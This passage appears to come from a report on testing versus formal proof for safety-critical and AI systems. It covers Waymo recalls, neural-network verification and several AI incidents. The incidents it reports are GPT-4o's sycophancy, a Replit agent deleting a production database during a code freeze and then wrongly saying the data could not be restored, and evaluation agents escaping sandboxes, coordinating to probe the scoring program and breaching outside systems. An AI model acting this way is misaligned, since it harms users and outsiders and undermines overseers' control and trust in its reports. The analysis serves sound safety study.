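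Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated its own car, stopped for a school bus, as an obstruction to the bus or to another priority vehicle, and the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

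| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | In the first known incident, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on before the stop arm folds back |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
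| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin stops for a bus, then passes it after a remote worker gives a wrong answer |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix worked |

The failure could have happened even if the feature and the new prediction method each worked correctly alone. The old predictions had not triggered the feature at school buses, and a test that compared the new predictions with what road users actually did would not have shown how the car would respond to those predictions. Similarly, the SQL database in SpecBench failed on combinations of commands that each worked alone.

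The failure was also rare enough that a fairly large test could miss it. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo said in early 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the number was 3,000, the cars had about 24,000 encounters in the eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the repair. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, or one per 2,000 encounters. At that rate, a test of 1,000 encounters drawn at random from real traffic would have had a 61% chance of including no such failure. The true rate must have been higher, since some violations, including the first known one, led to no citation.

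Waymo installed the fix after what it called "successful validation". By then, Austin's school district had itself documented violations by Waymo's cars. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo about the district's list of 19 incidents and its request that the cars stay off the roads when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused the request, a district spokesperson told CBS News, and its cars committed at least four more violations in Austin after the fix.

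At least one later incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes an empty robotaxi that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software then asked Waymo's remote assistance service whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had behaved correctly until it received the answer, so a test that covered only the car's own software could have passed. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

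In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing its fix. NHTSA has not yet established what caused them. Validation can show that a fix corrects the fault engineers identified without covering other ways the same violation can happen.

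Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is meaningful evidence of improvement. Before the fix, its cars received about 1.5 citations a week for this behaviour. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so the old rate would have produced about 30. By the 3/n rule, zero citations in 20 weeks puts the new rate at no more than 0.15 a week with 95% confidence, a tenth of the old rate. This estimate assumes that police and schools report violations as diligently as before, and it doesn't show which of Waymo's changes made the difference.

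Engineers could try to prove that the software choosing the car's actions will never make a car that has stopped for a school bus pass it before the signals end. They would need to show that no prediction about obstructing another vehicle can override the duty to wait. The proof would cover predictions that no test had produced, and attempting it should have exposed the conflict between the two rules before the August release. But it would not have prevented the January incident if it assumed that remote workers answer correctly. Covering that case would require the car to wait even when a remote worker says there is no bus, and the car would then sometimes block a road for no reason.

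Human drivers very often pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, four of them before the robotaxi did. Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than people are, and cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how often violations happen. The August release still had a new fault, which Waymo found only after its cars had begun passing buses on public roads.

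Two further Waymo recalls followed in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded and possibly impassable lane. Another NHTSA notice concerns cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo had not finished a fix for the construction zone problem when NHTSA issued the notice, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime. Such a restriction doesn't repair the software, but it protects even against faults that nobody understands yet, provided they occur only on the roads the cars now avoid.

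### A model that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests done before release in unusual detail.

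OpenAI had put the update through several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause, and with answers on subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of real users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it.
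- Staff who know OpenAI's standards for model behaviour spent time talking to the model. Some of them felt that something was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a written description of how models should behave, discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the good numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

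The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. According to OpenAI's account, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so training on them pushed the model towards agreement. The A/B test also measured these ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on it. The same weakness affects an agent that misreads a specification and then writes both the program and its tests.

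As at Waymo, the trouble seems to have come from a combination, in this case of changes that OpenAI had tested separately and that had each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Use had also moved away from what the tests covered. OpenAI was seeing people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and flattery does more harm there than in a question about code.

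OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals clearly showed a problem that the whole review had missed. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It is hard to name a property that a proof could have guaranteed here. "Never flatter the user" is not a precise specification, because the same sentence can be kind encouragement to one person and harmful to another. A simple program could guarantee a property of the release process, such as that no version reaches users until it has passed an evaluation for every behaviour the Model Spec discourages. That rule would have stopped this release, because there was no sycophancy evaluation. Whether a given evaluation would have caught the problem still depends on its tests and oracles.

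### An instruction in place of a barrier

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, while he was trying it out. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the running system. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

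The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, which gives Lemkin's account, says that the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It also says that the agent had direct access during development to the production database, which held the real business data. Lemkin had not realised that the version he was experimenting with and the live product shared a database.

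An agent can pass every test of whether its programs work and still run a destructive command while writing them. Tests of whether it obeys a code freeze would be more relevant, but they measure how often it obeys and could easily miss a violation that occurs once in 10,000 commands.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent called it "a catastrophic failure on my part" and claimed to have panicked. These replies are weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process behind the action. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

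Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit's main remedy was meant to cover every case. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Masad as saying that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". Replit's *Development and production* describes a design in which the agent's sessions connect to a development database and the published product uses a separate one with its own address. The agent may still ignore an instruction, but in this design a deletion destroys only development data.

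To prove that no command from a development session can change the production database, one can examine the session's connections without analyzing the language model. The proof assumes that the session has no other route to the live data, such as a production password that a user has pasted into a file. It also doesn't cover other ways an agent can damage a business, such as writing faulty code that the user then publishes.

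### Tests that broke into real systems

Testing Dijkstra's multiplier could not hurt anyone, because a wrong answer had no effect outside the test. An AI agent takes actions while it is being tested, so the test is safe only if something confines those actions. In July 2026, this confinement failed at OpenAI.

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased OpenAI research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was the main driver of the incident. OpenAI (2026) first made its role public on 21 July.

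OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents in SpecBench and ImpossibleBench had also pursued the score at the expense of the task, but the effects stayed inside those experiments.

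If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If the agents share a message board, they can all use that one discovery, but isolation would keep it from spreading. Testing one agent at a time would miss both the high combined chance of an escape and the spread of the method.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), and OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the models' own aims and conduct,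 as of security. There is less independent evidence about those months. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the guardrails in the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement about a situation that did not occur, and guardrails can detect an attack without stopping it in time. If the company is right, the test was more dangerous than ordinary use would have been, because the testers had removed protections that customers' systems keep.

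Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April. Anadolu Agency reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Both companies' evaluations relied on the environment assumption that the agents could reach only what the testers meant them to reach. The assumption was false, so a test of what a model could do in a sealed environment became an attack on outsiders. To protect outsiders, the testers needed to guarantee that no action by an agent under test could affect a computer outside the test. The most direct way to guarantee this is to have no physical connection between the test machines and other networks.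 If the test machines share equipment with the rest of the company, the argument that outside computers are safe must also cover that equipment. OpenAI's models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure.

OpenAI's plan after the incident includes tighter network access, stronger confinement, regular security tests of the research systems and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The network and confinement measures aim to prevent escapes or at least make them harder. Monitoring, however, has to recognise an attempt, so it is another component that will sometimes fail.

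Stricter isolation makes a test weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in use. An agent with no access to real websites, accounts or colleagues encounters fewer of the situations it will face after deployment, and it may recognise the test more easily. If testers restore that access to make the test realistic, a failure can harm people who never agreed to take part. Uber faced the same dilemma in Tempe, where a realistic test of its self-driving car required a public road.

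### A release that tests stopped

Reports of this kind leave out the failures that testing caught. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Systems at Replit and in the July evaluations had also failed to stay within scope, but this time OpenAI found the problem before any customer had the model.

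After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when measures such as A/B tests looked good. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. It also shows that testing is good at catching frequent failures, because they appear within a few runs.

Companies have little reason to announce products they never launched, so stopped releases probably get less attention than accidents. A list of published incidents therefore makes testing look less useful than it is. But we can't tell from the shelved release how many rarer failures the same tests would have missed. If OpenAI retrains the model and repeats those tests until it passes, Littlewood and Wright's warning about repeated attempts will apply to the version that passes.

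## What can be proved about programs and about neural networks?

Proofs about ordinary software are well understood, and researchers have looked for bugs in proved programs to see how much trust they deserve. Neural networks are programs too, but proving anything useful about them is much harder, partly because of their size and partly because it's often unclear what to prove.

### Proof by invariant

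Dijkstra gives the example of a program that finds the remainder when one whole number, a, is divided by another, d. It keeps two numbers, r and s.

1. Set r to a and s to d.
2. As long as s is no greater than r, double s.
3. As long as s differs from d, halve s, and then subtract s from r if s is no greater than r.

For a = 100 and d = 7, step 2 raises s to 112. Step 3 halves it to 56, 28, 14 and 7, and subtracts the first three of these from r, which leaves the right answer, 2. That is one passed test. To show that the program works for all numbers, Dijkstra uses *invariants*, conditions that hold at the start and that every permitted step preserves. This program has two:

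- The difference a − r is always a multiple of d. It starts at zero, and the program only ever subtracts s from r. Since s is always d times a power of two, the difference remains a multiple of d.
- Throughout step 3, r is at least 0 and less than s. This is true when step 3 begins, because step 2 stops only when s exceeds r. Halving s leaves r below 2s. If r is then s or more, the program subtracts s and brings r back below s.

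Step 3 ends when s equals d. At that point r lies between 0 and d − 1 and differs from a by a multiple of d, and only the remainder meets both conditions. The program also always stops, because repeated doubling takes s past r and the same number of halvings brings it back to d. The argument assumes only that a is not negative and d is positive, so it covers every such pair.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic on whole numbers up to 2a. On a computer whose largest integer is 2,147,483,647, the program fails for a = 2,000,000,000 and d = 1, because step 2 tries to double 1,073,741,824 and the result is one too large. The proof is still valid, but the machine doesn't meet the proof's assumption. Dijkstra admits that he and his colleagues broke such an assumption when they implemented the programming language ALGOL 60. They treated two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit,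 so a programmer could no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c. They soon reversed the decision.

### Refinement and machine-checked proof

Invariants are often hard to find for a finished program, so Dijkstra recommends developing the program and its proof together. In *stepwise refinement*, the programmer starts from the specification and repeatedly replaces actions with smaller ones, showing each time that the smaller actions achieve what the larger one was meant to. The repeated part of step 3 could begin as "halve s, then reduce r to its remainder modulo s". After the halving, r is less than 2s, so a single conditional subtraction carries out the second action. The rest of the proof depends only on what that action achieves, so a programmer can later replace the subtraction with something faster without rechecking the rest.

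Dijkstra wrote that the "pomp and length" of his own proof for a simple loop infuriated him, and proofs of large programs are far longer. People make mistakes in long proofs, so developers now use software such as Coq or Dafny to check them. They write the specification, program and proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

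If the checker works properly, a machine-checked proof guarantees that the program never violates its specification, even on inputs that nobody thought of. Everything else that must be correct for the running system to be correct is called the *trusted computing base*. According to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), this includes the specification, the verification tools, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware.

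### Bugs in proved software

Compilers allow an unusually direct comparison between proof and testing. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the correct result in advance.

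Over three years, researchers reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One was CompCert, whose developers had machine-checked proofs for most of its work, including its optimisations.

Six of the wrong-code bugs in CompCert were in its front end, the part that reads the source program, which the proofs did not cover. In one case, a program tested whether −1 is at most a number that can only be 0 or 1, and the compiled code wrongly returned "no". Two more bugs arose because the proofs assumed a formal description of the PowerPC processor that left out a 16-bit limit on a certain number in an instruction. CompCert generated an instruction containing −44,432, which does not fit in 16 bits. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the mistake did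 no harm.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, where the other compilers had many. CompCert's developers responded to the reports by extending the proofs to more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang's team had used about six years of processor time to test the development version and had found no program that it compiled wrongly. It was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

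Testing and repair also greatly reduced errors in LLVM, an open-source compiler without such proofs. Version 2.6 produced wrong code for about 2,500 in a million random programs. Version 2.8, released after the developers had fixed many of the reported bugs, did so for about two in a million. But Csmith generated both the programs that revealed those bugs and the programs used to measure the improvement, so LLVM may have improved less on programs that people write.

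Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with correctness proofs, each 20,000 to 54,000 lines long. In these systems, several computers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected one read operation to return a whole request and crashed when it got only part of one |
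| Verification tools | 3 | If the operating system sent the verifier a signal, it could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing in it prevented a server from carrying out a duplicated request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

They searched for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none in more than eight months. Such protocols are known to be difficult, and when the researchers surveyed known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many protocol errors.

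Three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, and a search that finds no bugs is itself only a test. Still, both studies found the errors at interfaces, where a proved part relied on an assumption about something outside it. In the distributed systems, these interfaces took up only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that testers should concentrate on them, and built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

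### Bounding a network's output

A trained neural network is also a program with a fixed text, a long formula containing many numbers. But stepwise refinement isn't possible, because the numbers come from training and aren't derived from a specification. A verifier therefore tries to prove that the finished network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated region.

The simplest method is *interval propagation*, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two ReLUs, the functions that replace negative numbers with zero:

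y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the first ReLU leaves this range unchanged. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.5 and −0.1, so the second ReLU always gives 0. Therefore y lies between 0.1 and 0.5. This proves that y is not negative for any of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

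Now let x₁ range from 0.2 to 0.8. The first ReLU gives between 0 and 0.7, and the second between 0 and 0.1. Interval propagation puts y between 0 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.2 and 0.7, so it can't prove that y is never negative, even though this is true. The bound of −0.2 combines the lowest value of the first ReLU, which requires x₁ to be at most 0.3, with the highest value of the second, which requires x₁ to be 0.8, so no input can produce both. In a network with many layers, such errors build up until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

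Better methods keep each bound as a formula in x₁ and x₂, so that terms can cancel. On the wider box, the first ReLU is never below ¼(x₁ − x₂), and the second is never above ⅛(x₁ + x₂ − 0.3). Substituting these gives

y ≥ ¼(x₁ − x₂) − ¼(x₁ + x₂ − 0.3) = 0.075 − ½x₂

Since x₂ is at most 0.3, y is at least −0.075. This bound is much closer to the true minimum of 0, but it still doesn't prove the property.

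### Exact answers and their cost

An exact method has to consider whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. Once both choices are fixed, y is a linear formula, and standard techniques can find its exact minimum. On the wider box, the four cases are:

- Both ReLUs are active. Then y = 2 − x₁ − 3x₂, which is at least 0.3.
- Only the first is active. Then y = x₁ − x₂, which is not negative.
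- Neither is active, and y = 0.
- Only the second is active. This would require x₁ to be less than x₂ while their sum exceeds 1, which is impossible in this box.

So the exact minimum is 0. Two ReLUs give four cases, but 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can usually rule out most of these without examining them individually, because many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout a small region of inputs.

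One of the test problems in the annual competition for such verifiers shows why. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe networks that encode logical puzzles called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is something like "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 when that clause is false and 0 otherwise. A pair of ReLUs can also restrict each variable to 0 or 1, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at both values and positive in between.

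Such a network can therefore reach a certain output if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast and exact would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. All known methods for solving these puzzles take time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle in the worst case, and the same is true of all known methods for exactly verifying ReLU networks.

### Splitting the problem

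*Branch and bound* combines bounds that are quick to compute with exact case analysis. The verifier first computes a bound. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating a ReLU as on in one half and off in the other. It then repeats the process on each half.

Splitting the range of x₁ once, at 0.6, makes simple intervals enough to settle the example. If x₁ is between 0.2 and 0.6, the second ReLU always gives 0, so y can't be negative. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8, the first ReLU gives at least 0.3 and the second at most 0.1, so y is at least 0.1. Harder problems may require millions of splits, and where the verifier splits greatly affects how long it takes. Davis (2026) reports consistent speedups in two such verifiers from *lookahead*, which tries out possible splits before committing to one.

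The classic application is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice. A typical rule might be that when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "no conflict". Researchers wrote ten such rules, and they check four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

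### What verifiers handled in 2025

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) announced the next one for July 2026 in Lisbon. The table lists some of the 2025 tasks. The tools did not necessarily solve every task in full, because a tool that ran out of time proved nothing.

| Task | Parameters in each network | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
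| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys numeric rules over ranges of five inputs |
| Cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | A controlled system stays within a safe set of states |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | A classifier gives the right label throughout a box around variants of a sentence |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | A small transformer's label for an image survives tiny pixel changes |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | An image classifier's label survives tiny pixel changes |
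| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | An image classifier's label survives changes to one pixel, several or all |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,082.

Cersyve is the closest of these tasks to Dijkstra's method. Its networks define a set of safe states for a controlled system, and the verifier must show that the system, once inside the set, never leaves it. The proof of this invariant covers the whole bounded range of possible states, not just the surroundings of a few examples. But the systems have only two to six state variables, and the proof depends on a mathematical model of how they move. In a similar task, the model is a neural network trained to approximate a small drone's flight, so a proof applies to the approximation, and the real drone may move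 differently.

Some developers also train networks to be easier to verify. One method calculates interval bounds during training and adjusts the network to keep the bounds narrow. This leaves the network less free to fit the data, but makes it simple enough for a verifier to handle.

Verifiers can have bugs too, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, the organisers counted 62 results from three tools as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and 55 of those came from SobolBox. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling, and its developer says that its claims that a property holds are high-confidence but unsound. α,β-CROWN had no such results under either rule, but agreeing with the other tools doesn't prove that it has no bugs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent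 program can check.

Rounding causes subtler problems. If we had split the example at x₁ = 0.5, the lower bound for the upper half would have been 0 in exact arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic can give about −0.00000000000000017, which would make the proof fail. An error in the other direction could make a false property appear proved. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore does not settle such borderline cases, just as Dijkstra's proof does not cover a machine whose integers are too short.

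### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* avoids most of these difficulties because it uses only the network's outputs. The operator adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and takes the most common class as the answer. The noise added to each number in the image is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose that noisy copies of an image get class A with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is larger. Then the most common class is also A for every image within a distance of

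R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

from the original. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. With the cautious choice p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The simplified formula has a geometric explanation. Moving the image by a distance R moves the cloud of noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. In the worst case for class A, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to this movement, and the probability of A falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ). That probability stays above one half as long as R is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

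The theorem holds for a classifier of any size, but nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. The operator has to estimate it from a sample, so the certificate is statistical. If 1,000 noisy copies all get class A, the 3/n rule puts p_A at 0.997 or more with 95% confidence, and the radius is 2.75σ. If 100,000 copies all get class A, the radius is about 4.0σ, so a hundred times as many runs increase it by less than half. An operator who certifies 1,000 images at 95% confidence should allow for up to 50 false certificates.

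The conditions for the 3/n rule are easier to meet here than in ordinary testing. A computer draws the noise independently from a known distribution, and no oracle is needed because the certificate concerns only which class is most common, whether or not it is correct. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a litter bin in almost every noisy copy, the operator gets a certificate for "litter bin".

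The certified changes are also small. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, a radius of 2.75σ is 0.69. An image of the size VGGNet-16 takes contains 150,528 numbers. If the change is spread evenly over them, each can change by 0.0018, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A larger σ increases the radius, but the network then has to classify noisier images and makes more mistakes.

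Conformal prediction is another statistical method for handling large networks. NNV, a tool in the 2025 competition, uses it on larger networks, where NNV's guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises every pedestrian

Robustness to small changes is a popular property to verify because it is easy to write down without defining any of the image classes. For a given image x, every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value must get the same class as x.

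One such proof covers far more cases than any test suite could. Each small colour image in the CIFAR collections consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, the proof covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions of an image. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size, and the next photograph of the same scene is almost certainly not among the versions covered, because even a slight camera movement changes many pixels by more than one level. Another competition task, MetaRoom, deals with camera movement directly, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

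Proving that a network recognises every pedestrian would first require a formal definition of which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian. The definition would have to include a person in a wheelchair and someone half hidden by a van, and exclude a face on a poster. Nobody has written such a definition, and if a computer could evaluate one, there would be little need to train a network for the task. Developers use labelled photographs instead, but the labels give the correct answer only for the images in the collection.

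Some images may have no single right answer. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides a classifier's error into three parts. One part comes from imperfect training and another from the limits of the chosen type of network. The third, known as the Bayes error, remains even for the best possible classifier, because different people may label the same image differently. A specification that demands one answer for such an image would be arbitrary.

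ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its inputs are already quantities such as distance and speed, so its designers can state rules about them. Some researchers try to give images the same kind of description. In one competition task, a network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, which represent the vehicle's distance and four other features of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can then try to prove that, over small ranges of the five numbers, the estimate is close to the distance used to generate the picture. The proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, and someone still has to show that real roads look like those pictures.

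Engineers can avoid defining a pedestrian by writing a specification for the whole car, such as a requirement that it always keep a certain distance from any object. The proof then depends on an assumption about how well the car detects objects, as it would have for Uber's car, and engineers have to support that assumption with tests.

### Attempts on language models

The transformers behind language models are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks, because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The ViT task in the 2025 competition used two image-classifying transformers, which its designers limited to two or three layers because verification is difficult. The models labelled only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. Proving that such a model's label is stable has limited value, because the label is often wrong.

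SafeNLP, the competition's task for text, covers two subjects: users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and medical questions. The proof procedure has four stages:

1. The researchers generate variants of a sentence by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase it.
2. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a list of numbers, and the classifier works with 30 numbers per sentence.
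3. The researchers draw the smallest box that contains all the variants of the sentence.
4. A verifier tries to prove that a small network with 128 ReLUs gives the right label everywhere in the box.

If verification succeeds, the proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them don't correspond to any sentence. The proof doesn't apply to a user's new paraphrase if it lies outside the box, and it guarantees the wrong label for any sentence with a different meaning that lies inside. The verifier also doesn't check Sentence-BERT, the model that maps each sentence to a point. The task's designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models, which is a much more modest goal than proving something about the larger models' answers.

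Proofs about a chatbot's answers face two further problems. First, the model chooses one token at a time and each choice becomes part of the next input, so a proof that starts from a range of possible prompts must follow every answer the model might begin to give. Second, the number of possible prompts is huge. Bounds could in principle cover many of them at once, but they loosen with every layer and every generated token.

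Even a verifier with unlimited speed would need a specification. "Never print this password" is precise enough to check, at least if it means the exact string of characters. "Never give harmful medical advice" is not, because no formula separates harmful advice from helpful advice, just as no formula identifies a pedestrian. Work like Davis's makes existing kinds of proof faster but doesn't supply such a formula.

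### The case against provable guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues argue from these difficulties that existing methods do not give provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned components, and that guaranteeing zero failures is infeasible in practice.

They argue partly from network size, since in their 2023 survey methods based on approximate bounds could handle up to about 10,000 neurons, while networks in real use had millions. They also point out that traditional software is sometimes good enough for engineers to consider it possibly perfect, whereas failures in neural networks are too easy to find for that. They argue that learned components usually lack a specification and work in open environments that nobody can describe completely.

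The argument from size has weakened somewhat, because verifiers keep getting faster and developers can train networks that are easier to verify. Faster verifiers don't help with the missing specifications or the open environment. Networks differ in these respects, so the conclusion doesn't apply equally to all of them. ACAS Xu has five inputs and precise rules, and a verifier can prove that a particular network obeys one of those rules. But the proof covers only the network's advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on the sensors, the pilots and whether the rules were right.

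In place of a guarantee without exceptions, Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical one:

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here the error is the component's failure probability over the operational distribution, and ε and δ are small numbers. A monitor would run alongside the network and accept its output only when the input resembles earlier ones that the network handled correctly. Rejecting everything would make the system safe but useless, so the monitor should accept as much as the evidence allows. The researchers calculate one bound for errors among accepted cases and another for how often the monitor misjudges whether it can classify an input, but they leave deriving a combined bound to future work. Both bounds depend on correct labels and on earlier cases being representative of future ones, so a faulty oracle or distribution shift would undermine them, as it would the 3/n rule.

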